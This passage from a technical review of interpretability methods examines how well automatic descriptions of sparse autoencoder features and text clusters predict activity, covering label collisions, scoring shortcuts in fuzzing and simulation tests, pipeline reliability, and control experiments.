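Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and still active on shortened exemplars. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, which means that a language model could use their descriptions to predict their activity very well. Yet 82 of the 1,347, or 6 per cent, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the generated texts were similar to the exemplars, annotators compared the two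 without knowing which kind of generated text they were judging. They rated 79 per cent of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the exemplars, against 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. Dissimilar generated texts therefore do not explain most of the failures.

The problem grows with the number of features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption. A general mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra texts because a more specific algebra feature is active instead, and the training objective rewards having fewer active features. The description "mathematics" then fits every exemplar but wrongly implies that the feature is active on algebra texts. The overall frequency of such exceptions is uncertain because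 the researchers had to leave out most of the features in the largest autoencoders, and those that remained may be simpler than average.

### When the same content appears in another language or script

A description such as "Olympic athletes" does not specify a language, so a reader will apply it to Serbian sentences as well as English ones. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features also respond to both languages. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert text between them without changing the words.

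Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword them. Native speakers checked a rewording of every sentence in each language and corrected the bad ones. Karne then selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version of a sentence, and whose automatic label described content rather than something like punctuation. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

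| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Even rewording a sentence in English stopped the feature from activating in 7 to 15 per cent of cases. At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for reworded English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic script. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language that are most common in the training data, which fits the order of the columns.

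The comparison between English and Serbian somewhat overstates the difference, because Karne chose features that were already active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. Comparing Serbian in Latin script with Serbian in Cyrillic is fairer, because neither version was used to choose the features. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin script (95 per cent interval 1.23 to 1.48).

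The study is better evidence about the features than about the wording of their labels. The results were almost the same with labels from two different language models, and when Karne kept the features whose labels did not describe content. Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature for athletes might have been active at the word "skier" in the Cyrillic sentence but not at the end, and would still count as a miss. Recording activity at every token would show how many of the misses are of this kind.

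### Descriptions that miss members

Overly narrow descriptions often come from exemplars that are too similar. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied automatically labelled features of Llama 3.1 8B. One was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but was also active on the exposure of a photograph. Another, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", and therefore on "coffin". Someone who checks only texts about hazards or coffee will find nothing wrong with either label. To find the errors, one has to sample texts that activate the feature and check whether the label fits them, which measures recall.

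A label can be too broad and too narrow at once. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was mainly active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Adding detail would not fix this label, because the label describes the wrong property.

Trying to avoid broad descriptions can make them too narrow. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe features from their directions. The model proposes several descriptions, another model writes texts from each, and the researchers run these texts through the model that contains the feature. Each description's score is the strongest activation that any one of its texts produces, and training favours descriptions with higher scores. This penalises descriptions that are too vague to produce an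 activating text, but it does not reward covering everything that activates the feature.

In one example from He and colleagues, GPT-5 described a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that description did not activate the feature at all. Their trained model described it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with several such titles activated it strongly. They conclude that their model found the exact trigger. The first description was clearly too broad, but the second may be too narrow, because a text full of film titles can't show whether an ordinary sentence such as "She hates Mondays" would also activate the feature.

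### How much a shared label tells about identity

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studies features that share the same label, which he calls descriptive collision. He examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

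McCann measures the effect in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. If nₐ features share label a, someone who has read the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to find the right one. A randomly chosen feature has label a with probability nₐ/N, so on average the label provides

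I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits. In McCann's data, the sum is 2.85 bits, which leaves 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as having to choose among seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). "Plural nouns" alone adds (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, which is about a third of what is missing.

The same calculation works for a small set, such as eight clusters of which four are labelled "sports", two "politics", one "weather" and one "obituaries". Identifying a cluster takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The label "sports" leaves four candidates, so 2 bits are missing, and "politics" leaves two, so 1 bit is missing. Half of the clusters are labelled "sports" and a quarter "politics", so the average shortfall is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 bits. The labels therefore provide 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58 per cent.

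This measure depends only on whether labels are identical, so numbering the repeated labels, from "sports 1" to "sports 4" and "politics 1" to "politics 2", would raise the result to 3 bits without making the labels more informative. Eight different random words would also score 3 bits. Labels that differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing also count as distinct. McCann's list has both "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms", as well as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases), so the labels probably overlap more than the figure of 2.85 bits suggests.

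Some of the sharing is harmless, however. The features come from two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns at several stages of its processing. Of the 106 labels that experts used more than once, 60 covered features in more than one layer. Anyone who looks up a feature also sees its model and layer, which McCann's calculation leaves out. But location doesn't distinguish all the features that share a label. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of more than five per combination, and all ten features labelled "she" come from the same combination.

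The sample also makes collisions more likely, since 13 of the 15 most common labels mention "singular" or "plural". A random sample of features would cover more subjects and probably share fewer labels, so the figure of 82.1 per cent describes this collection and not features in general. The experts could add notes to their labels, and in some notes for "plural nouns" they wrote that the feature is active in algebra, in scientific texts or mainly after prepositions. Keeping such notes with the labels would be a simple way to tell many of these features apart.

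McCann expects collisions to be more common among labels written by language models but did not measure this. He and colleagues provide some evidence from 2,000 features in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between layers don't affect the results. Their collision rate is high when features with clearly different directions have similar labels. It was 15.9 per cent for the default labels on Neuronpedia (a public website for exploring features), 6.7 per cent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7 per cent for labels by their own trained model. A better describer can evidently avoid many collisions. The default labels for a feature active on web page styling and another active on database code both began "Technical terms related to", while the trained model named HTML and CSS elements for the first and database migration code for the second. We can't tell from these rates whether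 people or models produce more collisions, because McCann counted identical labels in a different kind of sample.

### Detection scores and discrimination scores

The usual way to score a feature's description is detection. A language model reads the description and judges whether each test text activates the feature, and the score reflects how often it is right. McCann argues that such scores can't reveal collisions, and supports this with the proposition that two features must get the same detection score if they have the same description and are active on exactly the same test texts.

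The proposition is true but makes a strong assumption, as McCann acknowledges. If two features are active on exactly the same test texts, no description could separate them on those texts, and no test using only those texts could show that they differ. McCann argues that features with the same label tend to be active on similar texts, so their scores should at least be close.

A detection test can reveal that two features share a label only if its non-activating texts for one feature include texts that activate the other. Suppose that one feature is active on texts about coffee prices, another is active on texts about drinking coffee, and both are labelled "coffee". If a judge uses the label to tell 50 activating texts from 50 random ones, both labels will get nearly perfect accuracy, because random texts rarely mention coffee. If 25 of the random texts in the first feature's test are replaced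 with texts about drinking coffee, the judge will wrongly accept those 25, and accuracy will fall to about 0.75.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that measures how well a feature's description distinguishes it from similar features. For a feature f, the tester finds the k most similar features, where similarity is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each similar feature g, the tester draws pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. A language model then uses f's description to estimate how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher estimate, averaged over all k features.

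The label "coffee" fits a text about prices as well as one about drinking, so the model will be right about half the time and score about 0.5. "Coffee as a commodity" should score close to 1. Mislabeling the price feature "drinking coffee" would give a score close to 0. If a description separates its feature perfectly from six of eight similar features and not at all from the other two, its average score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or 0.875. The scores for individual pairs of features are more useful than this average because they show which features the description fails to separate from its own.

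McCann's formula has a small flaw: it counts a pair as correct only if one estimate is strictly higher, so a model that always gives both texts the same estimate would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting ties as half, as is usual for this kind of measure, fixes this. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. If 101 features shared the label "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.009. That seems far too severe, since the penalty is the same whether the other 100 features are close neighbours or belong to a different model.

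McCann does not report discrimination scores for any features, but Ronge and colleagues ran a rough test of the same idea. They took five features from one layer whose labels all mention coffee and chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels identified the features, each set of terms should activate its own feature most. This happened for only two of the five sets, but the choice of terms may explain some of the failures. For example, the feature that is active after "cup of" was unlikely to respond to a list of drinks without that phrase. The test would be fairer with full sentences drawn from texts that activate one feature but not another.

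### Accurate descriptions that hide an arbitrary boundary

Two features can divide a category in an odd way even when their labels differ and each label is accurate for the texts it was written from. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows similar features side by side so experts can look for such cases. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each used it for about two hours on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

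One expert compared a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with a feature active only on "state". Each description matched its feature's examples, and only the comparison showed that the first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The expert judged this boundary arbitrary and recorded the pair as an "incoherent split".

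An arbitrary boundary can still be described, though. "Words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" is short and clear, and would predict the first feature's activity better than the description without the exception. The simpler description is therefore too broad as a predictor, and a test that included the word "state" would have shown this. The describer saw only texts that activate the feature, so it could not have noticed the exception.

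Such splits seem to be rare. The experts labelled some features by hand and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. This gave totals of 57, 18 and 42 features in incoherent splits, or between 0.1 and 0.35 per cent. These are probably underestimates. The tool by default ruled out features whose directions were not similar enough, and when Kim and colleagues later compared the results with labels that one of them had prepared with help from Claude, each expert's session had found only 23 to 44 per cent of the features in this category. Even so, far more features, over 7,000 per session, were put in the category for those with no clear pattern. The automatic labelling was not very accurate, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but incoherent splits are unlikely to be the most common problem with these features.

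### What changes when clusters exclude one another

K-means puts each item in only one cluster, which makes shared descriptions easier to detect. Suppose clusters A and B have the same description and a reader applies it to the whole collection. No item the reader accepts is in both clusters, so the description's precision for A and its precision for B can't add up to more than 1. If A and B are the same size and the description fits all their members and nothing else, its precision is 0.5 for each. But two overlapping features with the same description could both have a precision of 1, because the same texts can activate both.

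A test in which the reader must assign each item to one cluster also exposes the problem. If two clusters have identical descriptions, the reader can only guess between them, so the expected recall averaged over the two is at most 0.5. A table of recorded clusters against the reader's choices will show that the errors are between those two clusters. Each test has to include items from both clusters, which is easy to overlook when checking one description at a time.

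The discrimination score also works for exclusive clusters, but the tester needs another way to find similar clusters. McCann's measure of similarity depends on texts that activate both features, and two exclusive clusters have no items in common, so their similarity is always 0. The distance between cluster centres is a sensible substitute. Drawing the pairs is simpler than for features, because no member of A belongs to B.

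McCann's calculation in bits also works for clusters, but it treats every feature as equally likely. For clusters, it often makes more sense to pick an item at random, so that larger clusters count for more. In the example with eight clusters, suppose that each of the four sports clusters holds 20 per cent of the articles and each of the others holds 5 per cent. Identifying an article's cluster then takes 2.72 bits on average, and the labels provide 1.02 of those bits. That is 38 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when all eight clusters are equally likely. The share falls because most articles are in the four clusters labelled "sports", and that label doesn't distinguish between them.

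When two clusters in the same clustering share a label, the label always leaves out whatever separates them. This differs from features in different layers, where two features can both represent plural nouns and the same label may be the most accurate choice for both. With clusters, the describer may have missed a real difference, as with BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money. Or the clusters may not differ in any way a person would recognise, because k-means with a large k will divide even a uniform group of texts. If several describers who have seen both clusters can't find a difference that predicts held-out assignments, merging the clusters is more honest than inventing two labels.

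Descriptions can fail to distinguish clusters even when no two clusters share a label. *Efficient Algorithms for Generating Provably Near-Optimal Cluster Descriptors for Explainability* (2020) describes clusters with sets of tags that the items already carry. No two clusters may use the same tag, and each description must cover a required number of its cluster's members, with as few tags as possible overall. If one cluster has the tag "football" and another has "finance", an article on a football club's debts may still carry both tags, so a reader can't tell from the descriptions where it belongs. To prevent this, the method would also have to limit how many members of other clusters each description fits.

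Some clusterings are nested, with broad clusters divided into smaller ones, so their clusters overlap as features can. The textbook page *Cluster labeling* points out that every document in a subcluster also belongs to the larger cluster above it. A describer therefore can't label the larger cluster just by looking for what distinguishes its documents from those in the subcluster. "Sports" may be the right label for the larger cluster even though it fits every document in the subclusters, as long as the subclusters' own labels distinguish them from one another. A fair comparison is between clusters at the same level.

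## Scores that can be reached without reading the description

Language models now score most descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, because there can be millions to check. A high score suggests that the description helped the model predict when the feature is active. But if the test items contain other clues to the right answers, even a useless description can score well. A description's score therefore counts as evidence only if it beats the description-free baseline, which is the best score a rule can reach on the same items without using the description.

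### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation. A language model reads a neuron's description and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron is active on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations over all tokens in all the test texts,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

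where a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 0 means that the predictions have no linear relationship with the activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a description should mainly separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, since a typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01 per cent of contexts. They proposed two tests that take less compute. In detection, a model uses the description to judge whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens are active in the texts that activate the feature and inactive in the others.

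The two tests can disagree. Suppose a feature is active on "of" in the names of universities, but its description is just "the word 'of'". Fuzzing is easy with this description, because the marks are on "of" in the activating texts and mostly on other words in the rest, but detection is hard, because nearly every text contains "of". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

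Yes-or-no tests need a measure that doesn't reward always giving the same answer. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating items that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating items that it rejects. With 20 activating and 5 non-activating items, a judge that always says yes is right 80 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 4 activating and 10 random texts per feature and a score based on accuracy. If that score is the plain share of right answers, a judge that always says no gets 10/14, or 0.71.

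### A rule that looks only at the marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The results came from 1,001 scoring runs, all but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Chen then tried answering yes whenever the centre token was marked, without using the description or the words. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979.

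The cue comes from how Neuronpedia builds its test items. To make an activating text, the software finds the token on which the feature is most active and cuts out a 17-token window around it. In 91.3 per cent of these windows, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. The software marks every token with at least 0.3 times the strongest activation, so the middle token nearly always gets a mark. In non-activating texts, it places the marks using a random number generator that it restarts from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same positions in all of a feature's non-activating texts, and hardly ever on the middle token.

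The number of marks also helps reveal which texts are activating. Each non-activating text gets as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up, but weakly active tokens in the activating texts get no mark. Non-activating texts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, and activating texts have 1.9. A rule that classifies a text as activating unless it has the number of marks used for that feature's non-activating texts scores 0.969.

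Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia stores the texts, the activations and the models' answers, but not which tokens were marked. The reconstruction uses the scoring software's current code, and Chen had to infer which version produced the stored runs. A wrong seed would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating texts. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre about a fifth of the time, and the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above the models' average, but the rule would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The result for the number of marks is safer because it doesn't depend on the seed.

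The language models rarely seem to have followed the centre cue. Chen checked this on another 50 features, using the items where the cue points to the wrong answer, of which there were 16 for each of three models. In 11 of these, the text activated the feature but the centre had no mark, and the models correctly answered yes to 9, 9 and 10 of them. In the other five, the centre was marked but the text did not activate the feature, and all three models correctly answered no every time. Sixteen items are very few, but a model that relied on the cue would have got nearly all of them wrong. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks works well, but these features may just be easier to recognise.

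So the models probably did use the descriptions, but a score of 0.838 is not enough to establish this. A scorer trained on such items might also learn not to rely on the descriptions. Chen trained a small model on stored texts from 360 features to predict which tokens are active. Its predictions on 100 other features had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activity. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, which is 83 per cent of the first figure.

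Other software has similar faults. Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma-2-2B use longer windows in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. Counting marks scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, always marks one particular position in non-activating texts. Answering yes whenever that position is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi shows the describer 10 of the 50 activating texts later used for testing, so those 10 are not held out. SAEBench avoids the problem with marks because its judge sees none.

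### Test items without the cues

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web pages for 49 features. Half of each feature's windows were random, and the other half contained an active token at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In a simulation test on these windows, it scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when they were shuffled so that each feature had another feature's description. A rule that always predicts activity at the same position scored at most 0.015.

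Jev scored 0.478 on the Neuronpedia texts and 0.331 on the natural windows. The lower score is better evidence that Jev used the descriptions, because on the Neuronpedia texts, predicting activity only on the centre token scored about 0.72 without using the description. The loss of this cue does not explain the whole drop, since the natural windows are also longer and contain a larger share of random text.

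Llama 3.1 8B also used the descriptions, scoring 0.194 on the natural windows with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It did no better than a rule that picks the best position for each feature separately, but that rule has an unfair advantage because it needs the true activations to choose the position.

The cue may raise the scores without much changing how the features rank. Jev's scores on the two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.87). Chen concludes that the stored texts have not been shown to rank the features wrongly, which is fair given one scorer and 49 features.

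Simulation has a further problem when the test mixes strongly activating texts with random ones. A scorer can do fairly well by recognising which texts activate the neuron, even if it has no idea which words do. Chen separates these two abilities with the formula

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

Here r_b is the correlation between the texts' average predicted and average true activations, and r_w is the correlation between the tokens' predicted and true deviations from those averages. The quantity η is the score from predicting each text's true average on all of its tokens, and η̂ measures how much of the variation in the predictions is between texts. For Jev on the natural windows, the within-text part of the score is 0.285 and the between-text part is 0.045, so most of the score comes from picking the right words within each text.

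For 400 neurons from the data released by Bills and colleagues, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Even a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts scores 0.227, because the files list the most strongly activating texts first. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used it. But a score of 0.160 on this collection doesn't show that GPT-4 could tell which words activate a neuron, so the part of the score that comes from differences within texts should be reported separately.

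Chen also derives a way to remove the cues from fuzzing. The balanced accuracy of a rule that uses only the marks can't exceed ½(1 + TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in activating and non-activating texts, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. Copying the marks for each non-activating text from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length would bring TV close to 0, and the limit close to 0.5. Chen has not yet built items this way.

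### How much the scoring pipeline matters

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of these choices for features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They scored each feature by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures how exclusively a feature's strongest activations come from the described concept.

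They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within),

where V_between is the variance between features and V_within is the variance of a feature's score when only the pipeline changes. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when the features' scores are no more consistent than chance.

| What changed (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
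|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a feature's score should not depend on which examples were drawn. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. The low values in the first row are less worrying, since a feature for program code may well behave differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found instability between two general collections of web text.

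Researchers often use these scores to compare kinds of sparse autoencoder. In this study, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the kind of autoencoder, for every measure and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the kind of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. This comparison favours the pipeline somewhat, because it adds up four sources of variation and one of the four text collections was program code. Much of the variation between draws averages out over hundreds of features, so it is a bigger problem for judging single features than for comparing averages. But changing the text collection can change the averages too. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections.

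Descriptions from different runs remained similar even when their scores varied widely, so comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal unstable scores. Repeating the scoring may be the only way to find out how stable a score is.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are harder to describe in a network with random weights, which hasn't learned any concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of each model with random weights, then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 features per autoencoder.

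In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smallest model, the trained version scored higher. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave the trained network new random noise in place of each occurrence of a word, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. If a feature is active only on "span", the description "the word 'span'" is easy to write and apply. Heap and colleagues measured how specific each feature is to single tokens by its entropy, −Σ q(t) log₂ q(t), where q(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. Entropy is 0 for a feature active on one token and 2 bits for one spread evenly over four. Features from random networks tended to have low entropy. In the trained networks, entropy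 rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features.

A high score for a feature of a random network may be correct, because "the word 'span'" may be a faithful description of that feature. But such scores don't show that the network has learned the concepts in the descriptions. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

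In SAEBench's tests on Pythia-1B, features of the trained network scored only slightly higher on detection than features of the same network before training. They did much better on tests with known categories, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography using a few features. Some of this advantage was already in the activations. A classifier that used them directly was right 94 per cent of the time for the trained network and 84 per cent for the untrained one. But the untrained network's features did no better than its raw activations, which suggests that they added little. Both results can be right, because detection measures whether a feature is easy to describe and the other tests measure whether it represents something useful.

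*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to the autoencoder instead of the network. With parts of the autoencoder fixed at random values, its features had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. In one version, where random directions determined when each feature was active, about 30 per cent of features still scored above 0.7. If the test used SAEBench's mix of texts, this last result is weaker evidence than the similar averages, because answering no every time would score 0.71.

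### Controls for cluster descriptions

Tests of cluster descriptions can go wrong in the same ways. Each control below rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled descriptions | The reader ignores the wording |
| Best description-free rule | The way the test was built gives away enough of the answers to explain the score |
| Random partitions of the same sizes | Information about the held-out items reached the describer |
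| Non-members matched for length, source and format | The reader relies on a superficial difference between members and non-members |
| Repeated draws with intervals | The exemplars or test items happened to be favourable |

Shuffling the descriptions lowered accuracy from 0.81 to 0.12 in the worked example with clusters A, B and C. In a yes-or-no test, shuffling should lower balanced accuracy to about 0.5. A stricter version gives each cluster the description of its nearest neighbour, which also tests whether the descriptions distinguish similar clusters.

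Shuffling the descriptions reveals only the shortcuts that the reader used, so it can't show that a test has none. On the 400 neurons from Bills and colleagues, Jev scored 0.197 with the real descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the descriptions. Yet the rule based on the order of the texts scored 0.227 without them. The report should therefore also include the best rule that ignores the descriptions.

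For the newspaper archive, such a rule might use an article's word count, date or position in the file. Suppose again that 10 of 100 held-out articles belong to the match-report cluster, and that a reader with the label "sports" accepts 40 articles, including all 10 members. The reader's balanced accuracy is (1 + 60/90)/2, or 0.83. If all 10 members but only 9 of the other articles have fewer than 250 words, a rule that accepts every article under that length scores (1 + 81/90)/2, or 0.95, so word count predicts membership in the cluster better than the label does.

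The researcher should choose the rule using the same part of the data that the describer used, then score it on the held-out items, because the best of many rules will look good partly by luck on the data used to choose it. The rule should not be a classifier trained on the full texts and their assignments, because such a classifier could learn the grouping itself, and a short description can't reasonably be expected to beat it.

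Matching means choosing non-members that resemble the members in length, source and format. If all the non-members in the archive test are also short agency reports, the reader can't use word count to identify members and has to rely on the content. But matching also hides part of what a description gets right, because a test with only short articles can't check the word "short" in "short match reports". It is better to run one test with matched non-members and another with a random sample of non-members, and report both results.

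To create random partitions, the researcher shuffles the cluster assignments among the items, keeping the cluster sizes, and repeats the whole procedure from choosing exemplars to scoring. The describer will probably still find something to write about ten unrelated articles, but the description shouldn't predict which other articles are in the group. If it predicts them better than chance, there may be a leak, such as keywords computed from all members or near-duplicate articles in the same group.

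This control is easy to pass, because nearby texts in an embedding usually have something in common. A harder version, similar to the autoencoders with random parts, uses randomly chosen articles as fixed centres and assigns every other article to the nearest one. If these groups are as easy to describe as the k-means clusters, good descriptions are not evidence that k-means found special groups. For claims about what a model has learned, the right comparison is with clusters of activations from an untrained copy of the model.

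Another check is to rerun the procedure from a different random state and see whether the same groups appear again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for features of a GPT-2 with random weights, even though these features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from another starting point. With k-means, one can rerun the algorithm from different initial centres and compare the partitions using the adjusted Rand index.

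Finally, the results of van der Ben and colleagues are a good reason to repeat the scoring with new exemplars, descriptions and test items. Suppose one cluster's scores over ten such draws have a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the mean is 0.08/√10, or about 0.025, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.68 to 0.80. A single draw could easily have scored 0.65 or 0.83. The interval is slightly too narrow if the draws share items, and it applies only to this cluster. An interval for the average over all clusters should also reflect how much the clusters differ, because repeated draws from the same few clusters can't show how well the method would describe others.

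## Whether the named property is what puts items in the cluster

Held-out tests can't separate two properties that always occur together, as match reports and scorelines do in the newspaper archive. Suppose a company clusters the letters it receives, and the legal complaints are the only formal ones. The descriptions "legal complaints" and "formal register" will get the same score, although the embedding model might be responding to the subject, the style or both. The difference matters once the company receives a letter that fits only one description, such as an informal threat to sue or a formal invitation.

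### Changing one property at a time

In this invented example, the experimenter separates subject from style by writing four versions of each of 50 letters, one for each combination of the two. The original embedding model computes a vector for each version, and the experimenter assigns each vector to the nearest existing centre. Rerunning k-means with the new letters would be a mistake, because they would move the centres and change the clusters being tested.

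| Share of versions assigned to the cluster | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal complaint | 96% | 24% |
| Other subject | 82% | 4% |

Formal style raises the share of letters that fall in the cluster by 72 points for legal complaints and 78 points for other letters, an average of 75. A legal subject raises it by 14 points for formal letters and 20 for informal ones, an average of 17. The subject has some effect, but style has a larger one, so "formal letters" is a better description than "legal complaints". If only formal legal complaints had a high share, neither property would be enough alone, and the description should name both.

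An assignment changes only when a vector crosses a border, so counting assignments can hide a real effect. A finer measure is the margin between the cluster's centre μₐ and the nearest other centre μ_b:

m(x) = ‖x − μ_b‖² − ‖x − μₐ‖² = 2x·(μₐ − μ_b) + ‖μ_b‖² − ‖μₐ‖².

The margin is positive when x is closer to μₐ than to μ_b. If an edit moves the vector by δ, the margin changes by 2δ·(μₐ − μ_b), so only movement along the line between the two centres affects it. Removing the legal content might lower every letter's margin from 0.30 to 0.05 without changing any assignment.

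Edits usually change more than the experimenter intends. An informal version of a letter will often be shorter, for example. One control is to reword each letter while keeping its subject and style. If 10 per cent of the reworded letters leave the cluster and 12 per cent of the informal versions do, there is very little evidence that formality matters. People who don't know the purpose of the test should also judge the subject and style of each version. It also helps to make the same change in several ways. If deleting "I hereby" has the same effect as rewriting the whole letter informally, the cluster may depend on that phrase rather than on formality.

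The test also works for a sparse autoencoder feature, since the encoder can process any new text. It is harder with hierarchical clustering, which merges items step by step and gives no rule for assigning new ones to clusters. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to place new vectors in existing clusters. For the last layer of BERT, it chose the right cluster 84 per cent of the time when BERT had been trained to tag parts of speech, and 68 per cent when it had been trained to judge film reviews. In an edit test that relied on this classifier, some of its errors would look like effects of the edits.

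### An early check on text clusters

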